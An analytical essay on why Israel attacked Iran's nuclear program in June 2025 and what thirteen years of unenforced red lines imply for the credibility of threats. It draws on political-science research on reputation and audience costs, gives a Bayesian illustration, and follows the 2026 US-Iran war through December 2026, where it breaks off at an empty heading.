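Attacking Iran had become less risky for Israel by June 2025, but the risk was still substantial. A later essay in The Jerusalem Post says the damage in Israel was far lower than even the most optimistic forecasts, so Israel's leaders attacked expecting more damage than the country suffered. The Wall Street Journal's account also calls the opening attack a huge risk, because Iran would have retaliated far more heavily if its commanders had scattered. Israel was evidently willing to accept serious harm, and the belief that Iran was becoming more dangerous may help explain why.

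The Hamas attack of October 2023 may also have made Israel more willing to accept Iranian retaliation. Amidror, the former national security adviser, said the attack's main lesson was that preventing threats from developing matters more than preserving quiet. A government that had come to think this way might attack even if neither Iran's program nor the expected retaliation had changed.

### Trump between April and June

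The American position changed within weeks. When Netanyahu visited the White House in April 2025, Trump refused to support an attack, and his advisers then bluntly told the Israelis that they could not attack alone. After the decision leaked, Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, concluded that an Israeli military option "appears definitively off the table" (Oren, in *After Trump 'Veto,' Dealing with Iran is Trickier for Israel*). In a tense call in late May, Trump again warned Netanyahu not to attack alone.

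By 8 June, Ratcliffe was telling Trump that Israel would very probably strike soon, with or without the United States. The New York Times reported that Trump's advisers had begun to think they might not be able to stop Netanyahu. Trump was also losing patience with Iran, which had rejected his proposal on 4 June, and he offered Israel intelligence support for the attack. A person familiar with the matter told Mekhennet and colleagues that reports of a rift were untrue. That may be right about June even if Trump's objections in April were real. Either way, Netanyahu had less reason in June to fear that an attack would lose him American support.

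Israel held off when Trump objected to an attack, then attacked on 13 June, when he no longer objected. Little else changed in the weeks between, so they offer a better comparison than any two years in the longer record. From the end of April to 13 June, Fordow would have added roughly 50 kg of 60 percent uranium at its reported rate, a little over one bomb's worth. None of the investigations describes a leap in weapons work over the same weeks, and Hezbollah and Syria had already ceased to be obstacles to an attack.

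Netanyahu blamed the delay on unspecified "various reasons", which Ynet News called operational. Shih and colleagues write that the start of American talks with Iran disrupted his plan. Israeli officials had decided in March to attack whether or not the United States took part, but attacking without American bombers is different from defying an American president. Nobody can tell from these events whether Netanyahu would have attacked in June against a firm American veto, or how long he would have waited.

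### Six moments from 2012 to 2025

For the longer period, the retaliation column in the table below is the least certain. It is based largely on what Hazan and Israeli officials said afterward, because Israel has not published its forecasts for each year.

| Date | Iran's position | Expected retaliation | US stance | What Israel did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Making 20 percent uranium, but short of one bomb's worth | High: Hezbollah, Hamas and Syria on Israel's borders, plus Iran's own missiles | Obama opposed an Israeli strike | Prepared a strike and called it off |
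| 2015 | Accepted limits on enrichment in July | High: Hezbollah intact | Obama had just concluded the agreement | Rejected the agreement but did not attack |
| 2018 | Still keeping to the limits when Trump left the agreement | High: Hezbollah intact | Trump neither approved nor ruled out a strike | No open attack on the program |
| 2021 | Enriching to 60 percent from April | High: Hezbollah intact | Biden wanted to revive the agreement | No open attack on the program |
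| Late 2024 | Well past the 2012 line, with early weapons research under suspicion | Falling: Hezbollah badly damaged, Assad overthrown in December | Biden urged Israel to spare the nuclear sites | Bombed air defenses and missile factories, then ordered preparations for a larger attack |
| June 2025 | 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium and disputed weapons research | Much lower from Israel's neighbors, but still serious from Iran | Trump had objected in April and May but did not stop the attack | Attacked the nuclear program openly |

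Expected retaliation tracks Israel's actions best. It stayed high through four dates on which Israel did not attack, began to fall when Israel carried out limited strikes on Iran, and was lowest when Israel attacked in full. Iran's position fits less well, because by 2021 it had gone far beyond the 2012 line and Israel had not openly attacked. The American stance fits except in 2018. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Trump in his first term did not give Israel a green light "but he was not flashing red either", yet Israel did not attack. Iran was then keeping to its limits, however, which gave Israel less reason to attack.

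The 2021 row is therefore the strongest evidence in the table against the claim that Iran's progress alone decided whether Israel attacked. A defender of that claim could answer that Israel's threshold lay somewhere between the program of 2021 and that of 2025, perhaps at weapons research. The table cannot rule this out, because Israel openly attacked the program on only one of the six dates. On that date Iran's stockpile was at its largest, the threat from Israel's neighbors was at its smallest, and American resistance was weaker than it had been weeks before, so any of the three could explain the attack.

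There was no year in which the cost of attacking was low but Iran's program was modest, so the effects of the two can't be separated. If Israel had held back in such a year, that would suggest it needed a serious nuclear danger to act, and if it had attacked, that would suggest a low cost was enough. Netanyahu was also prime minister on five of the six dates, so the dates are hardly independent tests.

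The cost of attacking and the state of the program also affect each other. According to Netanyahu, Iran sped up its weapons work because Israel had broken Iran's allies. If so, the same events lowered the cost of an attack and made the program more dangerous. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes a formal model with a similar result. A program's progress and the intelligence about it together explain when the United States takes preventive action in the model, but a better ability to strike can itself encourage a country to pursue a bomb. If something similar happened in Iran, establishing whether the cost or the program changed first may not identify a single cause.

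### Attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000

A larger set of cases points the other way. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) collects the instances between 1941 and 2000 when a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. These include the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Israel's bombing of Osiraq, and American plans against China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994. The paper develops four explanations for such decisions and tests them statistically.

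The perceived threat mattered most. States were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two countries strongly predicted an attack (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006, significant at the 1 percent level). Fox and colleagues reran the original code and data in 2020 and got the same estimate, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether the design was sound.

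In the working paper that preceded the article, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) wrote that their findings cast doubt on the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters such attacks. States accept substantial costs if they consider the threat grave enough. This seems to favor the view that Iran's program prompted the attack.

The study is less helpful on timing, because it explains which countries become targets, and Israel and Iran were hostile throughout the period from 2012 to 2025. They did attack each other directly for the first time in 2024, and the study's result on violent conflict suggests that this made a strike on the program more likely. But the data also include strikes that governments only considered. Israel was already considering one in 2012, so a factor that explains why a government considers a strike may not explain why it carries one out 13 years later.

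Fuhrmann's later case histories, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, give cost a larger role. He writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military costs. India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant partly for fear of condemnation. In a note, he acknowledges that many of these factors were not significant in the statistical study. With so few attacks to analyze, the study could easily have missed a real effect of cost.

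### The records that would settle it

Netanyahu told Israelis on 13 June that he had the November 2024 directive with him. Its full text and the accompanying intelligence papers would show whether he gave the order because weapons work was already under way or because Hezbollah's defeat had created an opportunity. Dated Israeli assessments of the secret weapons group would show which of his two accounts of the sequence is right.

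The military's forecasts of Israeli deaths and aircraft losses for 2012, 2021 and early 2025 would replace the guesswork about expected retaliation. Records of Netanyahu's conversations with Trump in April, late May and on 9 June would show whether he asked for permission or only gave notice. The most useful document would be the minutes of whatever meeting postponed the April attack. If ministers waited because Trump objected, even though their intelligence chiefs warned that Iran might soon have a bomb, then American support mattered more than the state of the program. If they waited because the chiefs said Iran was still months from a weapon, then the program's progress determined the timing after all.

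## How much a strike after thirteen years reveals about a government's threats

Until those records come out, outsiders have to judge Israel's threats by its visible actions. Israel let Iran pass several points it had warned against, and then it attacked. Graham Allison wrote in 2012 that letting Iran pass such points had "undermined Israel's credibility", as quoted in JTA's *Israel’s ever-shifting red lines, and what’s missing from the Iran debate*. He assumed that a government's threats become harder to believe after it fails to carry one out. Political scientists have argued about that assumption for decades.

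### Whether a lapsed threat weakens the next one

The assumption goes back to the early Cold War. Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, argued that if the United States failed to answer one Soviet probe, it would invite more aggressive ones elsewhere. In the strong version of this idea, a government's behavior in a territorial dispute in Asia affects what a different opponent in Europe will dare to try. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) write in *Revisiting Reputation* that the idea won acceptance more through its clear logic and strong policy advice than through empirical tests.

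Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, used historical documents to test whether leaders judge an opponent's threats by its past conduct. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he examined the European crises before the Second World War, the standoffs over Berlin in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Cuban missile crisis. If past conduct matters, German leaders should have believed British and French threats less each time those countries backed down. But Press argues in *The Credibility of Power* that German leaders believed the threats when the military balance favored Britain and France and dismissed them when it shifted toward Germany.

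The Berlin crises are a closer parallel to Israel's missed dates. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines for changing the city's status in 1958 and 1961, and let both lapse. Yet Press found no evidence that American policymakers used the Soviet record of backing down to predict what Moscow would do next. Marquez (2014), in *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*, quotes Press's general conclusion that opponents will believe a country that has the power to carry out a threat and an interest in doing so, "even if the country has bluffed in the past".

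Press also noticed that the same leaders who ignore an enemy's past conduct are careful about their own, because they expect the enemy to judge them by it. The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* suggests that one reason for this inconsistency may be that leaders assume the other side is inherently more aggressive and irrational.

If Press is right, Israel lost little by letting dates pass without attacking. Its threat was stronger by the spring of 2025 than in 2012 because its military position had improved. Reports of Iranian thinking fit this fairly well. Officials in Tehran reportedly believed that Israel wanted to attack but could not without Washington, a judgment about Israel's power, not its past bluffs.

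Jonathan Mercer had reached a related conclusion in a 1996 book, drawing on psychology and case studies. As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo summarize it, leaders attribute an adversary's backing down to circumstances, but they attribute its standing firm, which they dislike, to its character. A country can therefore earn a reputation for resolve among its enemies but not a reputation for weakness. Mercer added that even "victory in war does not guarantee a reputation for resolve". One objection is that a leader who thinks an enemy backed down because of its situation can still expect it to back down again in the same situation.

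According to Mercer's theory, Iran's leaders would have attributed Israel's restraint to Hezbollah's rockets or Obama's objections, and the 2025 attack to Israeli hostility. They would then have learned more from the attack than from the years of waiting. But the objection applies here too, because an Iranian official who thought American objections had held Israel back had good reason to relax while Washington was still negotiating. On 12 June 2025, the next round of talks was three days away.

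Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press and Mercer were wrong to look for the effects of reputation in the middle of a crisis, when leaders concentrate on new information such as troop movements. By then, leaders have already used the opponent's record to estimate how much it cares about the issue. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colonial possession. Once the crisis had begun, Argentine officials kept repeating that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but they no longer discussed the precedents, so a historian who read only the papers from the crisis would miss the effect of Britain's record.

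So the two researchers counted new disputes instead of reading minutes. Their data set covers 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001, including threats and shows of force. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. A country acquired a bad reputation by yielding in a dispute without using force, and a good one by using force and winning. They gave each event a value of 1 in the following year and subtracted 0.1 every year after that until it reached zero. They also controlled for military strength, distance, alliances, type of government and how many disputes the country had recently been in.

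A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. A country with no victory in the past ten years was 50 percent more likely to be challenged than one that had won the year before, although this result disappears without the control for recent disputes. Yielding had a weaker effect on countries other than the one that had won the concession, raising the chance of a challenge from them by about 60 percent. Reputation carried over poorly from one issue to another. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect. A change of leader made no measurable difference.

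This is good evidence that backing down leads other countries to start more disputes, but it is hard to apply to Israel. Letting a red line pass is not the same as yielding in a military dispute. Even if 2012 counts as yielding, the measure falls to zero in 2023, two years before the war. The study also measured how often other countries started disputes, not whether a threatened country believed a particular threat. The result on subjects is more useful here because it suggests that Iran had more to learn from Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria than from its wars in Lebanon and Gaza, though the more recent raid was already 18 years old.

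*When the world's at stake*, a reply to the two researchers in War on the Rocks, accepts that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but rejects the simpler claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Press holds that leaders judge an opponent's interests, and his critics answer that leaders judge those interests partly by past conduct. Neither view supports the idea that each missed Israeli date reduced the credibility of the next by a fixed amount.

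### What a leader pays for an empty threat

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat more believable. They can tie their hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for dropping, or they can sink costs into something like mobilizing troops, which is expensive whether or not a war follows.

Political scientists call the voters' punishment for backing down an audience cost, and it changes what the leader will later prefer. Suppose an attack would leave a prime minister 5 points worse off than doing nothing. If voters would take away 8 points for backing down, attacking becomes the smaller loss. An opponent who understands this should believe the threat.

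In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that the no-bluffing result leaves a puzzle, because the reasoning behind it does not seem to apply in every real case.

Israel used both methods in 2011 and 2012. The rehearsals and the order to be ready within 15 days were sunk costs, and Netanyahu's speech with the bomb cartoon looked like an attempt to tie his hands. The speech would be strong evidence that he meant the threat if Fearon's model described Israel well, which depends on whether voters punish empty threats.

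Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for such punishment in crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases that should have favoured the theory, with a clear ultimatum or an aroused public, and checked opinion polls, legislative speeches and newspapers to see what people had blamed their leaders for.

In the clearest case, Suez, Britain and France gave Egypt an ultimatum over the canal in October 1956, attacked when Egypt defied it, and accepted a ceasefire within about a week under American financial pressure. British voters hardly held the retreat against Prime Minister Anthony Eden. In a September poll, 49 percent disapproved of sending such an ultimatum and 34 percent approved. After the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. He soon resigned because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

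Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Leaders also seldom make threats so definite that they cannot back out. They can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, that they have already carried out the threat by less drastic means, or that they will act later.

Israeli leaders' later statements about Iran resemble all three. The statements may have been sincere, and Netanyahu was right in 2015 that Iran had not yet crossed his line, but they show how much the original threats had left open to interpretation.

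Survey experiments provide contrary evidence. When the political scientist Michael Tomz asked people about hypothetical leaders who had failed to carry out a threat, many disapproved, citing inconsistency and lost credibility. This held even after he accounted for their views on the policy itself. Snyder and Borghard reply that a survey draws respondents' attention to the broken threat, which news coverage often does not.

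Leaders can also feel committed by their own words, as President Kennedy did in 1962. In early September he warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. After learning that it had, he told his advisers that he should have said "that we don't care", because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, pointed out that they could still choose how to respond: "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an invasion. Netanyahu's red line also didn't specify what the response would be, or who would carry it out.

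The delay seems to have done Netanyahu little political harm. He remained prime minister for almost nine years after the speech, although Bennett and Barak both attacked the gap between his words and his deeds. A fair test, which Snyder and Borghard apply to their own cases, would compare his political standing with what it would have been if he had followed through, but nobody can know that. Their cases also involve threats made during a crisis, when the public is watching, and a red line drawn years in advance probably commits a leader even less. A sincere leader and a bluffer could both have given the 2012 speech at little political risk, so it is weak evidence of which one Netanyahu was.

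### Where the line was

An observer also has to decide what Israel had threatened to punish. A government that wants to stop another country from getting the bomb can draw its line at enrichment, weaponization or a nuclear test, and the other country can exploit any of these. Any limit on enrichment looks arbitrary, and the other country can pass it in small steps. Weaponization has a more obvious meaning but is easier to hide. A test is unmistakable, but it happens only after the country has built a bomb.

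Hymans and Gratias describe Obama's red line as "no Iranian nuclear weapon" and Netanyahu's as "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability". In their view, Netanyahu's position assumes that a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, is practically the same as a bomb. Anyone who accepts that assumption will think Israel waited far too long, but those who reject it may think Israel attacked before Iran had done anything to warrant it.

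Herzog, a retired general, doubted in 2012 that a red line on Iran would work, because the United States and other countries would have to share Israel's view. Having watched decision-makers up close, he also wrote that they "at the moment of truth become color-blind". In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) thinks the debate over Iran relied too much on tangible markers and neglected what Iran was trying to achieve. If Israel was privately judging Iran by its intentions, no particular size of uranium stockpile was ever its actual threshold for striking.

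For most of the thirteen years, Iran had not crossed the red line Israel set in 2012. The Algemeiner's *Washington Post Editorial Calls on Obama to Accept Netanyahu’s ‘Red Line’ Iran Strategy* quotes the Post's view that Iran had at first stayed "distinctly below the Israeli red line". The 2015 agreement then kept Iran below it for several more years. Israel therefore went either 28 months or a little over four years without attacking after Iran crossed the line, depending on whether the crossing is dated to Iran's stockpile of February 2023 or to the start of 60 percent enrichment in April 2021. The thirteen years of unenforced threats thus include more than eight in which this line gave Israel no reason to attack.

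### An illustration with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the strike should change an observer's mind. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data about Israel.

A government that threatens to attack might be one of three types. A bound government attacks once the other side crosses its stated line, unless something exceptional prevents it. An opportunist wants to destroy the other side's program and attacks when the risks of attacking are low, whether or not the other side has crossed a line. A bluffer does not intend to attack. Before looking at the record, an observer gives each type one chance in three.

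The observer then estimates how likely each type of government was to behave as Israel did. The chance of doing nothing for years after a crossing is 0.1 for a bound government, 0.9 for an opportunist, which would usually wait while an attack was risky, and 1 for a bluffer, which would always wait. Once the risks fall, the chance of a strike is 0.9 for the bound government, 0.7 for the opportunist and 0.02 for the bluffer.

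Using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, the observer multiplies the two chances for each type. This gives 0.09 for the bound government, 0.63 for the opportunist and 0.02 for the bluffer. The starting chances are equal, so they cancel out, and the observer divides each product by their total, 0.74. The revised probabilities are about 12 percent for the bound government, 85 percent for the opportunist and 3 percent for the bluffer.

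| Type of government | Chance of years of inaction | Chance of a strike once costs fall | Result if the line was at enrichment | Result if the line was at weaponization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound by its line | 0.1, or 0.9 if the line was at weaponization | 0.9 | 12% | 55% |
| Opportunist | 0.9 | 0.7 | 85% | 43% |
| Bluffer | 1 | 0.02 | 3% | 1% |

The percentages in the last column add up to 99 because of rounding.

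After the years of inaction but before the attack, the probabilities were 5 percent for the bound government, 45 percent for the opportunist and 50 percent for the bluffer. The attack nearly ruled out the bluffer, because an opportunist was 35 times as likely to strike as a bluffer. It did little to distinguish the other two, because a bound government was only about 1.3 times as likely to strike as an opportunist. The odds favoring the opportunist over the bound government were 9 to 1 before the attack and 7 to 1 after it.

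An earlier attack would have been much more informative. On the same assumptions, a bound government had a 0.9 chance of striking during the years when an attack was riskier, and an opportunist had only a 0.1 chance. If Israel had attacked in 2022, with Hezbollah intact, the observer would have been 90 percent sure that it was bound by its line. A riskier attack is better evidence of resolve because fewer governments are willing to launch one.

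If the real line was at weaponization, Iran's growing uranium stockpile did not require an attack, and a bound government could easily have waited, so its chance of inaction rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The products become 0.81, 0.63 and 0.02, and the results about 55, 43 and 1 percent. This one change makes the bound government the most likely type, though only narrowly. An observer who is unsure where the line was can combine the two versions, but would have to be at least 75 percent sure that it was at weaponization for the bound government to be as likely as the opportunist.

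The second version also assumes that Iran had reached the later line by June 2025, or that Israel believed it had. Israel said Iran had reached it, but American agencies did not think Khamenei had ordered a weapon. If Israel's leaders also had private doubts, a government bound only by that line would have had much less reason to strike. Lowering its chance of striking from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the probability that Israel's government was of this type to 29 percent, and makes the opportunist more likely again, at 68 percent.

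The reasoning can also become circular. If an observer concludes that the line must have been at weaponization because Israel did not attack earlier, nothing can discredit the threat, since any delay can be explained by moving the line. Evidence of where the line was has to come from before the attack, and it is mixed. Israel's vow to prevent an Iranian bomb was on record throughout, which suggests that the line was late in Iran's progress toward one. But in 2012 Netanyahu argued at length that waiting for weaponization would be too dangerous, and in 2021 Bennett said that Iran had crossed every line.

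Changing some of the other numbers affects the result less than one might expect. The figure of 0.1 is roughly the probability that a bound government with an even chance of acting each year would let a little over three years pass without acting. Counting only the 28 months after February 2023 doubles it to about 0.2, but an opportunist is still more likely than a bound government, by 76 percent to 22. An observer could also favor Israel more at the outset, but would have to think a bound government seven times as likely as an opportunist for the two to end up equally likely using the 0.1 figure.

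A more serious weakness is that the example treats a government's type as fixed. Israel could have been bluffing in 2012 and become willing to attack after October 2023, when, by Amidror's account, it stopped putting quiet ahead of prevention. Such a government would have a probability of 1 for the earlier inaction and 0.7 for the later strike, so it would fit the record slightly better than the opportunist does. The attack is therefore much stronger evidence against a lasting bluff than against a bluff in 2012. It also can't show whom the threats were meant for, because all three types could have used them to put pressure on Washington.

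A threatened country can stay safe from a bound government by stopping short of the line, but an opportunist will attack whenever the risks are low enough, even if the country stops short. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly describes a related difficulty, the "assurance dilemma": the more credible a threat becomes, the less credible the promise not to punish a target that complies. He counts Iran among his cases and finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. By attacking, Israel made its threats harder to dismiss, but it gave Iran little evidence that staying below a line would have prevented the attack.

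## Whether the threats and the strikes restrained Iran

Israel said its threats were meant to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and Netanyahu said in 2012 that a clear red line would do this without a war. The threats plainly failed to prevent war, since Israel has gone to war with Iran twice. But Iran had no nuclear weapon in June 2025 and, as far as outsiders can tell, still had none in early December 2026. How much the threats contributed to that depends on why Iran held back.

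### Why Iran had no bomb in 2025

The threats deserve the most credit if fear of attack explains Iran's restraint. Iran kept its stock of 20 percent uranium below Netanyahu's line in 2012 and 2013, and its officials made fewer threats to build a bomb when an Israeli strike looked more likely in late 2024. In March 2025 Khamenei at first ignored Trump's letter proposing talks. He reportedly gave in after advisers warned him that war with the United States, on top of the economic crisis, could bring down the government. But that threat came from Washington, and although Iran agreed to negotiate, it did not give up enrichment.

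The timing also strongly supports Iran's own policy as an explanation for its restraint. American intelligence agencies believe Khamenei suspended the weapons program in 2003, nine years before Netanyahu drew his red line. American forces invaded Iraq that same year, so fear of an American attack may have contributed. Khamenei also issued a fatwa, or religious decree, against weapons of mass destruction. One of his senior advisers, Kamal Kharrazi, said that Iran was technically able to build a bomb and that only the fatwa held it back, but that this could change if Iran's existence were at stake. If he meant it, a severe enough Israeli threat could have pushed Iran toward a bomb.

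The 2015 agreement best explains how much uranium Iran had, because Iran began enriching to 60 percent only after Trump withdrew from it. Israel's vow stayed the same throughout, so it can't account for the change. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) treats the bargaining over Iran's program as a case in which assurance, a believable promise to spare a country that complies, worked. The agreement doesn't explain why Iran still had no bomb seven years after the United States withdrew.

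These explanations overlap. Israel's war scare of 2012 probably sped up the sanctions and the talks that led to the agreement, so the threats may have restrained Iran indirectly. Iran eventually went far past the line Netanyahu had drawn at enrichment but stopped short of a weapon, so if fear restrained it, the vow about the bomb probably had more effect than the red line.

Records of Iranian meetings could separate these causes, as Iraqi records have done for Saddam Hussein. He recorded many of his meetings, and American-led forces captured the recordings after invading in 2003. The recordings show that he made fewer concessions as he came to believe nothing he did would end the sanctions. Iranian minutes might show officials arguing against a bomb because Israel would find out and attack. That would be evidence that the threats restrained Iran, especially if the same officials grew bolder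 whenever an attack looked unlikely. If officials instead cited the fatwa, even in years when they thought Israel couldn't strike, Iran's own policy would be the better explanation.

Without such records, the best evidence is how Iran responded as the danger rose, and that evidence is ambiguous. In the summer of 2024, soon after Iran and Israel first attacked each other directly, Iranian scientists were preparing to resume theoretical weapons research. The greater danger seems to have made a shorter path to a bomb more attractive, but Khamenei still did not order the building of a bomb.

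### The threats of early 2026

After June 2025 Iran's leaders knew that Israel and the United States were willing to bomb them. If carrying out a threat makes the next one more effective, Iran should have yielded more readily in 2026.

Trump relied on this effect. On 28 January 2026 he announced that a "massive Armada" was heading for Iran and warned that without a deal "the next attack will be far worse", citing the strikes of the previous June. The United States was assembling its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq, and it wanted Iran to dismantle its nuclear and ballistic missile programs. Freilich, a former deputy national security adviser in Israel, writes that Iran was meanwhile building new and deeper nuclear facilities at Natanz and Isfahan and could soon have dug up the enriched uranium buried there in 2025. The strikes had evidently not persuaded Iran to abandon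 its nuclear program.

Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Oman on 6 February and met again in Geneva in the middle of the month. On 20 February Trump set a ten-day deadline, and the two sides held a third round of talks on 26 February.

Accounts conflict over what Iran offered. Witkoff, the chief American negotiator, said that Iran insisted on its right to enrich, rejected a proposal for zero enrichment and boasted that its 60 percent uranium was enough for 11 bombs. Diplomats familiar with the talks said he had misrepresented that exchange, and that Iran had offered to suspend enrichment for several years. On 27 February the Omani foreign minister, Badr Al-Busaidi, who was mediating, announced a breakthrough, saying Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium, to dilute what it had and to accept full verification by the IAEA. The negotiators planned to meet again on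 2 March. Israel and the United States attacked on 28 February and killed Khamenei at his compound in Tehran.

If Al-Busaidi was right, the 2025 strikes had made American threats more effective, because Iran was now offering limits on its uranium that it had refused before, but the attack came while Iran was making these concessions. If Witkoff was right, Iran refused the main demand despite the American fleet nearby and the recent war, and the 2025 strikes had achieved little. Both accounts may be biased, since mediators tend to overstate progress and Witkoff's government had a war to justify. In either case, Iran did not avoid an attack by yielding to a threat.

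The nuclear program was only one cause of the war. Mass protests broke out in Iran in late December 2025, and in January the security forces killed thousands of people. The government counted 3,117 dead and the rights group HRANA about 7,000, while some estimates were several times higher. On 13 January Trump told the protesters that "help is on its way". Ben-Yishai's *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (2026) traces the war to that promise. In his account, Netanyahu quickly brought Trump a plan to fulfill it, and in February Israeli military intelligence found an unexpected chance to kill Iran's top leadership within minutes. Trump also aimed to destroy Iran's missile industry and navy and neutralize its allied militias, according to Chatham House's *Trump asked questions of Iran when he did not know the answers* (2026). Two weeks before the attack, Trump had said that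 regime change would be "the best thing that could happen".

Ben-Yishai and Freilich both reject the charge that Netanyahu dragged Trump into the war. Freilich says that in the weeks before it, Trump was pushing to attack and Netanyahu was asking for a delay. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Netanyahu persuaded Trump at the White House in February to wage a joint war, unless the two men swapped positions within weeks. Whoever pushed for the war, its aims included bringing down the Iranian government, so nuclear concessions alone might not have prevented it. The war is therefore weak evidence that Iran ignored a threat it could have averted with nuclear concessions.

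### From the April ceasefire to December 2026

Iran retaliated against Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil. Trump had predicted a war of "four to five weeks", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Months Into the Iran War* (2026). In the sixth week, on 7 April, he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran made a deal. Hours later the United States and Iran accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had mediated.

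Two days later Iran was still stopping ships in the strait, though the threat had appeared to work. It also claimed that the Americans had accepted its own ten-point plan. Talks in Islamabad ended on 12 April without an agreement, and the United States began a naval blockade. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely. According to an analysis in Egypt Independent (2026), his strategy of threatening overwhelming force had failed several times, and his threats must look empty in Tehran.

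Israel next struck Iran openly on 8 June, even though Trump had said publicly that he didn't want it to. Israel had bombed Beirut after weeks of attacks by Hezbollah, and Iran had fired missiles at Israel in response. Katz (2026), in *Striking Iran without US green light strengthened Israeli deterrence*, argued the same day that Iran had counted on Trump to restrain Israel, and that by attacking anyway, Israel had shown it could act without explicit American backing. In Katz's view, Trump could now tell Iran that he wanted a deal but couldn't control Israel if Iran refused to compromise.

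Katz was addressing a weakness in the earlier threats, since Iranian officials had long believed that Israel could not attack without Washington. But he also thought it more likely that the two governments had coordinated the strike, because American forces would see any Israeli aircraft flying to Iran. He replied that the appearance of independence is enough to deter Iran. That works only if Iran's leaders don't also conclude that the strike was coordinated. Freilich had written during the spring fighting that Israel's freedom of action toward Iran was "almost nonexistent". Israel was also responding to Iranian missiles, as it had in 2024, so the strike gave Iran little new information about what Israel would do over enrichment.

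Events over the next ten days gave Katz's argument only limited support. WPLG's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that American aircraft struck Iran on two successive nights after Trump said Iran would "pay the price" for stalling, and that Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum meant to halt the fighting and reopen the strait while negotiators spent 60 days on a final agreement. Force may have hurried Iran into signing, but the memorandum left the nuclear program for later, and the United States lifted its blockade and waived sanctions in return. Ben-Yishai called the memorandum a strategic low point for Israel, partly because Iran had used Trump to limit what the Israeli military could do in Iran and Lebanon. Such limits were nearly the opposite of the independence Katz had celebrated.

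The memorandum soon ran into trouble. Trump said Iran had "completely agreed" to nuclear inspections, but Tehran denied it, according to CBS News' *Trump says Iran "completely agreed" to nuclear inspections*. On 25 June a projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait, and several days of strikes followed. Trump wrote that if he had to finish the job militarily, the Islamic Republic "will no longer exist!" Shortly afterward Iran launched missiles and drones at American sites in Kuwait and Bahrain. Geo News' *Iran, US 'agree' to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026) reports that both sides then agreed to stand down. Israel was bombing Hezbollah again that weekend, but the Iranian attacks in that report were all on Gulf states and American forces. Katz might count that as deterrence, although Iran was answering American strikes, not Israeli ones.

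The ceasefire broke down on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. Two days later Trump said talks would continue but the ceasefire was over (CNA, *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Iran Deal Has Collapsed* cites an estimate that Iran had by then earned at least $5 billion from oil exports under the memorandum. It argues that Trump had no good military option left, because defeating Iran would take an invasion by hundreds of thousands of troops, and in one poll 60 percent of Americans already thought the war was not worth it.

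Swan's *Trump calls Iran war's political toll a 'small price to pay'* reports that by November daily fighting over the strait was at its most intense since the summer. Iran was attacking ships under American escort, shooting down American drones and firing on American bases, and US bombing in response had not deterred it. In a speech on 4 December, Trump said that the United States had sunk all 159 ships of Iran's navy and destroyed about 90 percent of its arms factories (RealClearPolitics, *Trump Warns Iran at Reagan Forum*, 2026). "We can finish them off whenever we want," he added. If his figures are right, Iran was still fighting over the strait after losing most of its conventional forces.

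Israeli leaders disagreed about what to do next. After an inconclusive election, Israel's president had asked Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, to try to form a government. Eisenkot said on 23 November that he saw no immediate threat from Iran that required military action before a new government took office. Netanyahu soon warned of direct and serious dangers and accused those who played them down of political motives. According to the Polish report *Były szef Mosadu wzywa do wojny z Iranem* from RMF24, Netanyahu was pressing Trump to attack as soon as possible, but Trump was reluctant.

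### What the bombing did to the nuclear program

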